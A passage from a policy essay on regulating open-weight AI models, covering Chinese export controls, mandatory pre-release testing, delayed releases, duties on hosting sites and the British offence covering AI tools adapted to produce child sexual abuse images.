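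China has encouraged open weights while keeping the option of controlling them. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that in July President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Models already available for download would therefore stay outside the controls, but the government might still be able to stop a new model's first release, since the model is not public before then. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese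 AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

### Testing, delay and duties on hosts

Governments could require tests before release without deciding in advance which models to ban. For open weights, the tests would have to cover a version of the model with its refusals removed. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Governments would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. The developer might have to remove the dangerous knowledge, offer the model only as a hosted service or delay release until defenders have prepared.

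Mandatory testing in one country would miss models published elsewhere, so it could put that country's companies at a disadvantage while attackers downloaded foreign models. Amodei thinks tests would have to be global, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

Z.ai has already tried a delayed release, giving selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights. Partners can use that time to look for flaws in important software and report them, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a fix. The delay was also only about a tenth as long as the head start that Mythos users had. A longer delay would help defenders more, unless a competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime.

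After publication, hosting sites could be required to remove dangerous models when someone reports them, and to check accounts that upload large numbers of modified models. 10a Labs argues that acting against the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies would affect availability more than acting against the models' makers. Copies of removed models would survive elsewhere. Because many people use modified models lawfully, a removal duty would also need a clear definition of what to remove. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content, but this does little about modified models because removing a model's refusals is not generally illegal.

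Companies that run models for customers are better placed than download sites to prevent misuse because they can filter requests. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies on monitoring. Requiring them to prevent misuse could affect many users of the largest models, which don't fit on home computers. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion weights, needs about 160 GB of memory even when compressed to 4 bits per weight. A determined attacker could still install it on rented machines, though the effort might deter a casual one.

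### The British offence

The clearest case for banning a kind of model concerns sexual images of children. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce these images, because testers might otherwise commit a crime by producing them.

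The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. An ordinary image generator is legal even if a user could misuse it, but a version trained further to make images of child abuse is illegal. Kapoor and colleagues recommended a similar distinction for sexual images made without consent. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but that a crackdown on models tailored for abuse was "feasible and warranted".

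Most of the argument for restriction is unusually strong here. The harm is well documented, and a model made for this purpose has no lawful use apart from authorised testing, so a ban affects almost no legitimate users. A ban cannot remove copies that offenders already have, but making possession an offence lets the police act when they find the model on a seized computer, even if they find no images. It also gives hosting sites a clear reason to delete such models. An offender who adapts a general model at home may still escape notice.

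The same approach is harder to apply to hacking, because security testers need models that can attack computers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already deals with this problem for ordinary hacking tools. It generally punishes people who make or supply a tool if they intend it for crime or believe that someone is likely to use it that way, so whether supplying a program is legal can depend on who supplies it. A similar rule for modified models could cover someone who advertises one on a criminal forum, but it would be much harder to use against a developer who publishes a general model.
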